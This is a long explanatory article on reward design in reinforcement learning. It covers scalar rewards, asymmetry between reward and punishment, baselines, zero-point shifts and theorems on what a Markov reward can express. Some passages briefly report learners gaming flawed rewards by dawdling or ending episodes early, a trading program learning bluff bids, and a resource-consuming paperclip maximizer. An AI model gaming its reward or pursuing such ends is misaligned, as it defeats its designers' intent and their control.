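# Asymmetric and richer feedback in reinforcement learning, compared with a single scalar reward

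## How reinforcement learning turns good and bad outcomes into one number

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behavior to increase its total reward over time. Engineers have used this method to train robots, game-playing programs and, recently, the large language models behind chatbots. The reward is positive for a good outcome and negative for a bad one, which makes praise and blame opposite amounts of the same quantity. People who teach machines do not use praise and blame this way, and researchers have tried richer kinds of feedback, such as separate learning from reward and punishment, comparisons between two answers, and written criticism.

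The computer game in *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006) illustrates the standard approach. People taught a virtual robot named Sophie to bake a cake in a simulated kitchen. These trainers could give feedback but not instructions. They dragged the mouse upward to send a green "good" message or downward to send a red "bad" one, and the size of the colored box set the message's strength.

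The game first converts the trainer's messages into numbers. "Good" at full strength is +1, "bad" at full strength is −1, and weaker messages fall in between. The game also gives its own rewards of −0.04 for every step that leaves the cake unfinished and −1 for a disaster such as putting the eggs in the oven. The algorithm cannot distinguish a trainer's −1 from the −1 for ruined eggs. Thomaz ran the game to test whether people use a reward channel as this design assumes.

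### States, actions and returns

A state describes the situation at one moment, including everything about the past that matters for what comes next. In the kitchen, it records Sophie's location and the location and condition of each of five objects. The bowl, for instance, can be empty or hold flour, eggs, both, or mixed batter. An action is a choice open to the learner in a given state. Sophie can go left or right, pick something up, put it down, or use one object on another. The learner's policy is its rule for choosing actions, often a probability for each action in each state.

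A reward follows each action, but the learner's objective is larger than the next reward. It is the return, the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that says how much a reward one step later counts:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Suppose a trainer says "good", then "bad", then "good" again, at full strength each time, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The rewards are +1, −1 and +1, and the return is 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 = 0.91. If the "bad" had come first, the return would have been −1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 0.71. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so the first sequence has a return of 1 and the second has a return of −1.

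Learning algorithms depend on a second way to compute this sum, which works backward from the last step. The return at any step is the reward at that step plus γ times the return from the next step on. In the first sequence, the return is 1 from the last step, −1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1 from the second step, and 1 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = 0.91 from the first step, as before. The value of a state is the learner's average return from that state onward if it follows its policy. The value of an action in a state is the average return from taking that action first and following the policy afterward.

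The choice of γ greatly affects how much later rewards count. Thomaz set it to 0.75, and one complete cake recipe in the thesis takes 28 actions. At the first action, a +1 for the finished cake would count for 0.75²⁷, or about 0.0004, while a trainer's +1 for the third action would count for 0.56. Early in the recipe, nearly all of the return therefore comes from rewards within the next few steps.

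The kitchen task is episodic, which means that it ends and the learner can earn no more reward. A disaster ends the trial, and Sophie starts again with everything on the shelf. A continuing task, such as regulating the temperature of a chemical plant, never ends. Discounting keeps the return finite in such a task. For example, a reward of +1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. With Thomaz's numbers, a reward of −0.04 at every step forever adds up to only −0.16 at γ = 0.75, while an immediate disaster gives −1. Whoever picks the rewards and the discount factor therefore also decides how much wasted time counts relative to a disaster.

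### Two learning rules

Sophie learns by Q-learning, one of the most widely known reinforcement learning algorithms. The program keeps a table of estimates, with an entry Q(s, a) for the value of each action a in each state s. After taking an action, receiving reward r and arriving in a new state s′, it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate among the actions available in the new state. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is a new estimate of the return, which combines the reward just received with the best estimated return from the new state. The bracket is the gap between this estimate and the old one. The learning rate α is the fraction of that gap closed by each update, and Thomaz set it to 0.3.

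This example starts with zeros throughout the table and ignores the −0.04 penalty. When Sophie tips flour into the bowl and the trainer sends +1, the entry for that action rises from 0 to 0.3. A −1 would have lowered it to −0.3. The next time Sophie takes an action that leads to the state where she can tip in the flour, the entry for that earlier action rises by 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.0675, even if the trainer sends no reward. Sophie picks actions at random, with weights that depend on the table, so both actions become more likely.

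Policy-gradient methods change the policy directly and need no table of values. The policy here is a formula or a neural network with adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, which determine the probability π(a | s, θ) of taking action a in state s. The simplest version of the rule is

θ ← θ + α G ∇ ln π(a | s, θ)

The last factor, ∇ ln π, points in the direction in parameter space in which the probability of the action the learner took increases fastest. The rule moves the parameters in that direction in proportion to the return G, so a positive return makes the action more likely, a negative return makes it less likely, and a return of zero changes nothing. The logarithm makes the step larger for rare actions, which compensates for common actions being updated more often.

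For example, suppose a policy stores one preference score for each of two actions, both actions start at a probability of 50%, and α is 0.1. A single return of +1 raises the probability of the chosen action to about 52.5%, and a single return of −1 lowers it to about 47.5%. Because probabilities add up to 100%, any probability the chosen action loses goes to the other actions. With two actions, a negative return therefore makes the alternative more likely. With thousands of actions, the lost probability is spread over all the others, without indicating which one would have been right.

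Both rules represent "good" and "bad" only as the sign and size of a number, so they cannot record that a trainer meant "undo that" or "right idea, wrong bowl".

### The reward hypothesis

This design assumes the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated in 2004. The hypothesis is that everything people mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of as" maximizing the expected value of the "cumulative sum of a received scalar signal".

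Reinforcement learning uses a scalar reward, which is a single number, so it has to combine praise and blame into one total. Because the total is a sum, a later +1 can make up for an earlier −1. The learner maximizes the expected value of this total, meaning its average over chance, so a coin toss between +1 and −1 is exactly as good as a certain 0.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) point out that anyone who accepts both this definition and Sutton's hypothesis has to conclude that solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI. They also show that the hypothesis holds only if a person's preferences meet certain conditions. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) are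 more skeptical of the hypothesis's standing and count it among the dogmas that have shaped the field.

### Where the number comes from

Neither learning rule depends on where the reward comes from. Often a programmer decides in advance how to assign it. A chess program might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. A robot that collects empty cans might get +1 per can and −3 whenever its battery dies and someone has to rescue it. By choosing these numbers, the programmer has decided that three cans make up for one rescue, before any discounting. Bowling and colleagues distinguish between rewards the learner can compute from its own observations and rewards supplied by an outside designer with their own goals. The rewards from Sophie's trainer are of the second kind, and the trainer may well see things in the kitchen that the state description leaves out.

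A human trainer can rate only a limited number of actions. Developers of language models therefore often collect some human judgments, train a second model to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward. This model of human preferences can score millions of answers that no person will read.

The remaining source is an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. This kind of reward is called a verifiable reward. Unlike preference-based methods, it requires no human labels during training (*Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping*, 2025). The checker can be a program that compares mathematical expressions. It can also be a suite of unit tests (*Soft-SVeRL*, 2026), which are small programs that run code and compare its output with the correct output.

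Checks like these take little compute, but not every task has one. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), the task is to propose better ways of building language models, and testing each proposal requires a training experiment that uses a lot of compute. The researchers instead train a model to predict how much each proposal would help, use the prediction as the reward, and occasionally run a real experiment to correct the predictions.

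### Training a language model this way

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a single character. To apply reinforcement learning, developers treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action (*DéjàQ*, 2026). The model is the policy because it assigns a probability to every possible next token. One complete attempt at a task is called a rollout and corresponds to one episode.

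*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a typical procedure for mathematics problems. The model writes out its reasoning and puts its final answer in a marked box. A program extracts the answer and compares it with the known solution. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. A policy-gradient method then adjusts the model's parameters, and the cycle repeats over a large set of problems.

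The reward is given once, at the end, and in the simplest version every token in the rollout shares it. A solution with nine correct steps and a mistake in the tenth gets 0, the same as one that is wrong throughout. Other aims have to be combined into the same number. For example, the objective in *DéjàQ* subtracts a penalty when the model's probabilities drift too far from those of a reference model, usually a copy from before this stage of training.

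In the plain policy-gradient rule, a reward of 0 would leave a wrong answer's probability unchanged. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) lists Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) as the methods in common use. Both use the advantage instead of the raw reward. The advantage is how much better an action is than what the current policy would do on average in the same situation. GRPO estimates it by sampling several answers to the same problem and comparing their rewards. If some of the answers are right, a wrong one scores below the group's average, so training makes it less likely.

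Even a simple reward of 0 or 1 has been enough for large gains. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) credit reinforcement learning with marked improvements in how well models reason and follow instructions.

"Negative reinforcement" means something different in psychology than in some reinforcement learning research. In psychology, it means that an action becomes more frequent because it removes something unpleasant. For example, a driver fastens the seat belt sooner next time because doing so stopped the warning chime. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses the term for training on wrong answers to make them less frequent, which psychologists would call punishment.

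## In what sense positive and negative reward are symmetric

Saying that positive and negative reward are symmetric can mean that a loss cancels an equal gain in the return. It can also mean that the zero point is arbitrary, so rewards of 1 and 0 pose the same problem as rewards of 0 and −1. Or it can mean that a reward of −1 changes the learner in an equal and opposite way to a reward of +1. These claims are easy to confuse, but they hold under different conditions.

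### Whether a loss cancels an equal gain

Rewards of +1 and −1 cancel exactly in the return if they arrive at the same step, but not if discounting shrinks the later one. With γ = 0.9, a +1 followed one step later by a −1 gives a return of 0.1, and the second reward would have to be about −1.11 to cancel the first.

Positive and negative rewards that cancel in the return also may not cancel in what the program has learned. Suppose a Q-learning program has a learning rate of 0.3, as Sophie's did, and a trainer gives an action a reward of +1 and later a reward of −1. If there are no other rewards, the table entry for that action rises from 0 to 0.3 and then falls to −0.09, because the second update moves it 30% of the way from 0.3 to −1. In the opposite order the entry ends at +0.09, because the more recent reward has more weight.

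### Moving the zero point in a task that never ends

In a continuing task, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the return from every state. With γ = 0.9, adding 2 to every reward raises every value by 20. Every policy gains the same amount, so the best one stays the best. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) includes a short proof that such a shift also leaves every advantage and the difference in value between any two states unchanged.

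The shift can still make learning harder. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop of three states, A, B and C, with a reward of 3 for moving from A to B and 0 for the other two moves. At γ = 0.99 the values of the states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Each value includes a shared offset of 100, and only the small remainder helps in choosing between the states. If the program first subtracts the average reward of 1 from each reward, the values become 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01.

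A program that starts with zeros in its table has to learn the shared offset separately for every entry, and errors in the offset can hide the differences that matter. Naik and colleagues tested this on a queueing task, in which Q-learning decides whether to admit arriving jobs to a limited set of servers. An accepted job earns 1, 2, 4 or 8 depending on its priority, and a rejected job earns 0. They made five versions of the task by adding −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward. The best policy is the same in all five, but ordinary Q-learning learned very differently across them. When the program estimated the average reward and subtracted it, learning was similar in every version.

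### Moving the zero point in a task that ends

In an episodic task, the same shift can reverse the best policy. Suppose a robot in a maze gets −1 per step until it reaches the goal, which is five steps away. At γ = 0.9, going straight there gives a return of about −4.1, and wandering forever gives −10. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step earn +1. Going straight to the goal then gives about 4.1 and wandering forever gives 10, so the best policy is never to reach the goal.

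The difference arises because an episode that has ended is equivalent to one that continues forever with a reward of 0, and the shift is not applied to those zeros. If the designer also added 2 for every step after the goal, both returns would rise by 20, to 15.9 for going straight there and 10 for wandering. A shift is also harmless if every episode has the same length, or if there is only one undiscounted reward per attempt, as when a checker grades a finished mathematical answer.

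This problem has affected algorithms for adversarial imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a move came from the expert, and the learner's reward depends on D. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) compares two common formulas for this reward, −log(1 − D) and log D. Both increase with D, so both favor moves that resemble the expert's, but the first is never negative and the second is never positive.

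Their example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. With the always-positive formula, a fully trained discriminator gives about 0.3 for the expert's first move, 0.477 for the final move, and close to 0 for stepping back from the second state to the first. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of about 0.77. A route that steps back once and repeats the first move has a return of about 1.06, so the learner does better by dawdling. (Loops like this one, called positive cycles, also appear when people praise a learner step by step.)

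With the always-negative formula, the learner instead ends episodes early to avoid further penalties. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the first effect survival bias and the second termination bias. Either bias can make it appear that the learner has imitated the expert successfully. For example, when the aim is to stay in play for as long as possible, an always-positive reward can produce a good policy almost regardless of what the discriminator has learned.

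The two papers differ on whether allowing both signs is enough. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* reports that rewards that can take either sign are unbiased and can overcome both problems. Kostrikov and colleagues found that one such formula still led learners to finish early, because the discriminator easily recognizes the learner's clumsy moves at the start of training, which makes most rewards negative. They have the program learn a reward for the state after the episode ends, instead of fixing it at 0.

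### Baselines and the speed of learning

Policy-gradient methods have a standard way of moving the zero point without changing the task. They subtract a baseline b from the return before each update:

θ ← θ + α (G − b) ∇ ln π(a | s, θ)

As long as the baseline does not depend on the action the learner chose, it has no effect on the average update. This is because the action probabilities always sum to one, which makes the average of ∇ ln π over the policy's own choices zero. The baseline does affect how much individual updates vary around that average.

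For example, suppose a learner chooses between actions A and B with equal probability, and A gives a reward of 1 while B gives 0. The policy stores a preference score for each action. For A's score, the factor ∇ ln π is 0.5 when the learner picks A and −0.5 when it picks B. Multiplying this factor by the reward gives an estimate of the gradient, the direction and size of the best change to the score.

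| Rewards for A and B | Estimate after A | Estimate after B | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 11 and 10 (10 added) | 5.5 | −5 | 0.25 | 27.6 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 (baseline of 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0 and −1 (baseline of 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

With 10 added to both rewards, the learner strongly reinforces whichever action it tries, and the slight edge for A emerges only over many tries. The learner must average 441 tries to get an estimate as precise as a single try gave without the added 10. With a baseline of 0.5, every try gives exactly the right estimate. The last row describes a trainer who blames B but never praises A. The learner then changes after the wrong choice instead of the right one, but the mean and variance of the estimate are the same as for a trainer who only praises.

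Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) show in *Beyond variance reduction* that a baseline does more than reduce variance, which many researchers have treated as its only benefit. They used a choice among three actions with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and started the learner with a strong preference for the worst action. They computed the baseline that minimizes variance, then compared baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below it, which give equal variance.

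All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best action, while some runs with the lower one got stuck on the second-best. A low baseline makes most results count as good, so the learner becomes more likely to repeat whatever it just did, which Chung and colleagues call committal behavior. When the baseline is high, most results count as bad and push the learner toward the alternatives, which can slow learning but makes getting stuck less likely. Even the baseline with the lowest variance sometimes led to the second-best action.

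In a simpler test with two actions that gave rewards of 1 and 0, they set the baseline to −1, which has the same effect as changing the rewards to 2 and 1. They did 100 runs at each of three step sizes. The learner ended on the worse action in 5% of runs at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest. They also prove that the learner can choose the worse action forever.

These results come from the natural policy gradient, a variant that takes larger steps for rare actions. The plain policy gradient is safer, and Chung and colleagues prove a convergence result for it. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that the natural policy gradient also reaches the best policy if its baseline is the value of the current policy. The paper suggests that a baseline may help mainly by keeping the policy from committing too early, and secondarily by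 reducing variance.

A shift has a similar effect on Q-learning. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, point out that shifting the rewards is equivalent to changing the initial value estimates. Suppose the estimates start at 0 and a designer subtracts 1 from every reward. At γ = 0.9, the true values fall by 10, so the initial zeros become far too high. The estimate for each action the program tries soon drops below the estimates for untried actions, so it tries those next. A positive shift makes the zeros too low, and the program keeps repeating the first actions that bring a reward.

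Sun and colleagues tested the negative shift in a grid maze where the only reward was +1 at the far corner. With the shift, Q-learning found the corner much faster than without it, and also beat a method that gives bonuses for rarely visited places. The positive shift is useful when a program must learn from a fixed log of past behavior and cannot experiment, because low estimates for untried actions keep the program close to what the log covers.

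Earlier theoretical work had concluded that an uninformed learner may need exponentially many steps to find a goal. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) proves that a small penalty for every action, or a change in the initial values, is enough to make the problem tractable.

### Whether −1 is the mirror image of +1

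With two equally likely actions, a positive reward for one has exactly the opposite effect of a negative reward for it, but a third action breaks this symmetry. Suppose a policy chooses A, B and C with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The learner takes A, receives +1 or −1, and updates its preference scores by the plain policy-gradient rule with no baseline. The step size is 1, which is large enough to make the changes visible.

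| Action | Probability before | Score change after +1 | Probability after +1 | Score change after −1 | Probability after −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | +0.4 | 74.1% | −0.4 | 43.8% |
| B | 30% | −0.3 | 18.4% | +0.3 | 44.1% |
| C | 10% | −0.1 | 7.5% | +0.1 | 12.0% |

Praise and blame change the scores by equal and opposite amounts, but A's probability rises 14 percentage points after praise and falls 16 after blame. The second update is not symmetric even in the scores. A second +1 for A would raise its score by only 0.26, because A is already likely, while a second −1 would lower it by 0.56. If the trainer praises A once and blames it once, A ends at about 65% or 66%, depending on the order, rather than returning to 60%.

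Positive and negative reward also differ in the information they carry. A positive reward for A identifies an action worth repeating, but a negative reward for A doesn't identify what to do instead, so the update redistributes the probability A loses according to the learner's existing preferences. B receives most of it because B was already more likely than C. If C is the right answer, the learner has improved only slightly, and B is now 3.7 times as likely as C instead of 3 times.

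The same arithmetic applies to a language model choosing its next token. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* derives that a penalty raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to their current probability. Reward raises the score of the chosen token and lowers all the others, and repeated reward can narrow the model to a few answers. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves that when a model has a few plausible next tokens and a huge vocabulary of unlikely ones, the probability a penalty removes from one plausible token goes mostly to the other plausible tokens. This is useful if the right token is among them, but a penalty does little to raise the probability of a token the model almost never produces.

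Q-learning also introduces an asymmetry, because it updates an action's value using the highest estimate in the next state. When a trainer praises Sophie for tipping flour into the bowl, the actions that lead up to it gain value too. When the trainer blames her for it, the preceding action loses nothing as long as any alternative in the next state has an estimate of 0. Blame affects earlier actions only once all the alternatives have negative estimates as well.

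### The debate over positive and negative motivation

The AI researcher Richard Ngo started a forum debate about these questions by remarking that if goals are reward functions, the difference between positive and negative motivation means little, because it depends on where one sets the zero. He thought the difference becomes clear if goals are instead models of the world, which can depict things to approach or avoid.

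One participant replied that rewards allow approach and avoidance too. A learner that moves toward every action, but toward one more than the rest, will end up taking that action more often, because its probabilities have to add up to 100%. Shifting the zero point doesn't change the average update, but it makes individual updates noisier, with variance that grows roughly with the square of the shift. The participant speculated that people have a built-in baseline, adapted to the rewards of the ancestral environment, and that this is why pleasure and pain feel different.

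The proof sketch in this reply slightly overstates the case by implying that any shift away from the average reward adds noise. Chung and colleagues give the formula for the baseline that minimizes variance, and it generally differs from the average reward, so a small shift can reduce the noise. Large shifts do add noise, as the reply says.

The main objection to the argument was that it depends on the learner trying nearly everything. In a very large world, a learner can sample only a tiny part and has to generalize from it, and a badly placed zero point for reward might ruin the learning altogether. The experiments on baselines support a version of this objection, because some learners settled on the wrong action even when they had only two or three. But those experiments do not test generalization to unfamiliar situations, which was the core of the objection.

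Alex Turner, another AI researcher, argued in a separate discussion that the zero point of reward can affect how a learned policy chooses between two actions, even if the difference in reward stays the same, though it does not affect optimal policies. Positive reward strengthens the internal machinery that led to an action, such as a tendency to approach juice, while negative reward weakens it. A strengthened tendency may then carry over to other situations.

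Suppose one learner gets +1 for juice and 0 for water, and another gets 0 for juice and −1 for water. Once fully trained, both choose juice. Partway through training, the first may have learned to seek juice and the second to avoid water, so they could choose differently in a room with juice, water and milk.

A third account in the forum debate starts from how simple animals move. The roundworm *C. elegans* keeps going when things improve and picks a new direction at random when they get worse. The participant who proposed it argued that human thought works similarly. An appealing idea, such as standing up, leads straight to action, while an unappealing one gives way to another, half-random thought.

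On this account, zero is the expected value of abandoning the current plan and trying another. It serves as a baseline. If every outcome improved by the same amount, the expected value of a new plan would rise too, and the animal would behave as before. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory of utility also has a fixed zero, which it assigns to what a person already knows to be true. In that theory, winning a lottery can be extremely good news while losing is only slightly bad news, because the ticket holder expected to lose.

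Another participant in the debate compared the two kinds of motivation to steering someone with beacons. In a hallway, two repelling beacons, one on each side, can hold a person at a chosen spot. In an open field it takes a ring of them, and a person who starts outside the ring will stay out. A single attracting beacon at the chosen spot works in both places.

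## Which goals a single summed reward can express

Choosing the best zero point doesn't help if no assignment of rewards fits the goal. The reward hypothesis implies that some assignment always does. Whether this is true depends partly on whether the rewards must reproduce a person's whole ranking of policies or only make the right policy score highest. It also depends on whether the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. Most of the theory concerns Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and sometimes the next state.

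### The case for a single number, and the reply

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that all the abilities that make up intelligence develop because they help a learner earn more reward. A squirrel that minimizes its hunger needs perception to identify good nuts, memory to find the ones it buried, and social intelligence to bluff about where they are. A learner that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects might need to understand tides, persuade people to help and eventually build a pebble-collecting company. The paper's main evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and discovered new opening sequences.

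"Reward is enough" claims that pursuing one simple reward in a rich enough world would produce intelligence, which is different from the reward hypothesis. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles could be very intelligent even if many human goals had no matching reward. But the paper also says that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and risk-averse preferences, and it treats learning with several objectives as a special case.

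*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) disputes both points. It treats a list of rewards, or vector, as the general case, since a single reward is a list of length one. It also points out that a weighted sum can miss some trade-offs. Suppose three driving policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on speed and comfort. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced policy always gets 4 and one of the two extreme policies gets at least 5, so no weighting selects the balanced policy. However, tossing a coin between the extremes gives an average of 5 on both scales, so the balanced policy appeals only to someone who cares about each trip rather than the average over many trips.

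Part of the case against a single scalar reward comes from biology. Animals pursue food, water and social contact, and their brains value food more when they are hungry, so the relative value of these goals keeps changing. But a scalar reward can depend on the state, and the state can include how hungry the animal is, which weakens this evidence.

Vamplew and colleagues also worry about safety. The pebble collector reminds them of the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips. In a milder example, a program that trades a household's solar power might learn to submit bluff bids because they are profitable. They want designers to keep objectives separate so that people can inspect and adjust the trade-offs, and so that a system can defer to a human when it is unsure which trade-off that person would want. They concede that this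 would not guarantee control over a superhuman system.

### A task that no Markov reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, turned the question into mathematics by defining three kinds of task that a designer might have in mind:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** Every acceptable policy must have the highest possible return from the starting state, and every other policy must have less. In a looser version, the acceptable policies may differ in return as long as each beats all the unacceptable ones.
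- **A partial ordering of policies.** The designer might call some policies great, some good and some bad, and leave the rest unranked.
- **A partial ordering of trajectories.** A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, here of a fixed length. This kind of task covers instructions such as reaching the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least reaching a halfway point in under twenty.

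They prove that for each kind there are environments and tasks that no Markov reward captures. One of their examples has two states and two actions. In a version of it, a robot walks back and forth between rooms A and B and flashes a red or blue light on each visit. The designer wants a different color in each room and doesn't mind which room gets which color. The state records only which room the robot is in.

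The robot starts in room A. Let A-red be the total discounted reward it would earn in room A by always flashing red there, and define A-blue, B-red and B-blue in the same way. The return of each policy is then a sum of two of these numbers.

| Color in room A | Color in room B | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | A-red + B-blue | Yes |
| Blue | Red | A-blue + B-red | Yes |
| Red | Red | A-red + B-red | No |
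| Blue | Blue | A-blue + B-blue | No |

The two acceptable returns have the same total as the two unacceptable ones, because each pair contains each of the four numbers once. Suppose the acceptable policies tie for best with a return of 10 each. The unacceptable returns then also add up to 20. Neither can exceed 10, so both must equal 10, and all four policies are equally good. The looser version also fails, because two returns cannot both be higher than two others with the same sum.

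Abel and colleagues also give a procedure that decides whether a suitable reward exists. It computes how often each acceptable policy visits each state, with later visits discounted, and does the same for the "fringe", the policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single action. The acceptable policies must have equal returns, and these must exceed the return of every fringe policy by a margin ε. A policy's return is the sum of its discounted visits to each state multiplied by that state's reward, so these requirements are linear in the rewards, and linear programming can find the largest possible ε. If it is positive, the procedure outputs the rewards. In the two-room task, the fringe consists of red–red and blue–blue, and ε cannot be positive, so no suitable reward exists.

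The procedure runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows manageably with the size of the problem. Abel and colleagues tested it on 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets had no matching reward. The share of sets with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

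Another experiment used a designed reward in a small grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways on each move. Only two policies, both very cautious, counted as acceptable. With the designed reward, Q-learning quickly found one of them. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on policies that were close to the acceptable ones but not identical.

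The two-room task shows that the problem extends beyond full rankings, because the designer asked only for a set of best policies. Making a single policy the only best one would be easy, for example with a reward of 1 for red in room A and blue in room B, and 0 otherwise. The original task can also be solved with a reward that depends on history and gives +1 whenever a flash differs from the previous one. Adding the previous color to the state has the same effect.

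Some of the paper's tasks cannot be expressed even by a reward that depends on history. For example, a designer may care what a robot would do in a room it never enters. Two policies that differ only in that room produce identical experience, so no reward based on experience can distinguish them.

### The conditions behind the reward hypothesis

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences instead of policies. They represent a goal as a ranking of histories and of gambles between them, where a history is everything the learner observes and does. They prove that a Markov reward can reproduce this ranking if and only if the ranking meets five conditions. The first four come from the expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s.

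| Condition | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good | Serving both justice and mercy, for someone who thinks the two cannot be compared |
| Transitivity | Preferences do not run in a circle | Preferring apples to bananas, bananas to chocolate, and chocolate to apples |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same third one, at the same odds, does not change which is better | Earning as much as possible while keeping average harm below a limit |
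| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and worst of three outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one | Avoiding a death that no gain could justify risking |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same event before two futures multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on the event | Flashing a different color in each room |

Bowling and colleagues use a constrained goal to show how independence can fail. In a simplified version, a risky option earns 1 and has a safety score of −1, while a safe option earns 0 and has a safety score of +1. The goal is to earn as much as possible while keeping the average safety score at least 0.

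A coin toss between the two options earns 0.5 on average with a safety score of 0, so it is better than the risky option, which breaks the limit. Mixing the coin toss and the risky option each half and half with the safe option reverses this preference. The coin toss mixture earns 0.25 on average with a safety score of 0.5. The risky mixture is now better, because it earns 0.5 and its safety score of 0 is within the limit.

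The fifth condition gives the reward its step-by-step form, with a discount factor that Bowling and colleagues allow to vary from event to event. Because this factor cannot be negative, an earlier event can shrink or erase the difference between two futures but cannot reverse it. The two-room task fails the condition because blue is the better next color after a red flash, while red is better after a blue flash.

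This theorem concerns the whole ranking, including gambles that may never come up. It also shows that a reward based on history can express a ranking that meets only the first four conditions. Such a ranking still has a numerical value for every history, so the designer can set each step's reward to the change in that value. This may require the reward to depend on everything that has happened. Even a reward based on history cannot express goals that break any of the first four conditions, because ranking by average reward always meets them.

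*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* bases its critique on this theorem. Writing down a Markov reward commits the designer to all five conditions, and the paper questions whether this is always appropriate. Completeness, for example, requires a walk on the beach and a breakfast to be comparable. The paper does not reject the hypothesis, and even says it doesn't deserve to be called a dogma, since it has guided much successful research. It recommends knowing what a reward leaves out and considering other ways of describing goals.

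They also argue that independence rules out risk-sensitive goals, citing the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million replaced by nothing in both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $1 million to prefer the 11% chance as well.

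*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that Bowling and colleagues have settled the reward hypothesis on its own terms. It argues that living things also have a different kind of goal, surviving long enough to reproduce. Objectives such as keeping a steady temperature serve this goal. The argument is about whether evolution fits the picture of an agent with a fixed objective, and it does not affect the theorem.

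### Several objectives, aversion to risk, and what could have happened

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, look at three common types of goal. They note that a Markov reward can make any policy optimal that always takes the same action in the same state. They therefore require the reward to rank all policies correctly. In a complex environment a learner rarely finds the best policy, so the order of the imperfect ones matters.

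When there are several objectives, a Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies only if that ranking corresponds to a fixed weighted sum of the objectives' scores. Apart from trivial cases, this rules out putting objectives in strict order of priority, maximizing the lowest score, counting how many scores reach a threshold, and maximizing one score once another has reached a threshold.

A reward based on history would not help with these goals, because they compare averages over many attempts. Suppose policy A scores (1, 0) on two objectives, policy B scores (0, 1), and the goal is to make the lower average as high as possible. The lower average is 0 for each policy, but choosing between them by coin toss before each attempt averages 0.5 on both objectives, so the coin toss is better than either policy. Under a single summed reward, the coin toss's expected return would be the average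 of A's and B's, which cannot be higher than both.

The result on risk is more favorable to rewards that depend on history. A cautious person might prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists often model this preference by applying a function that rises more slowly as the total grows, such as the square root. The certain 5 is then worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66.

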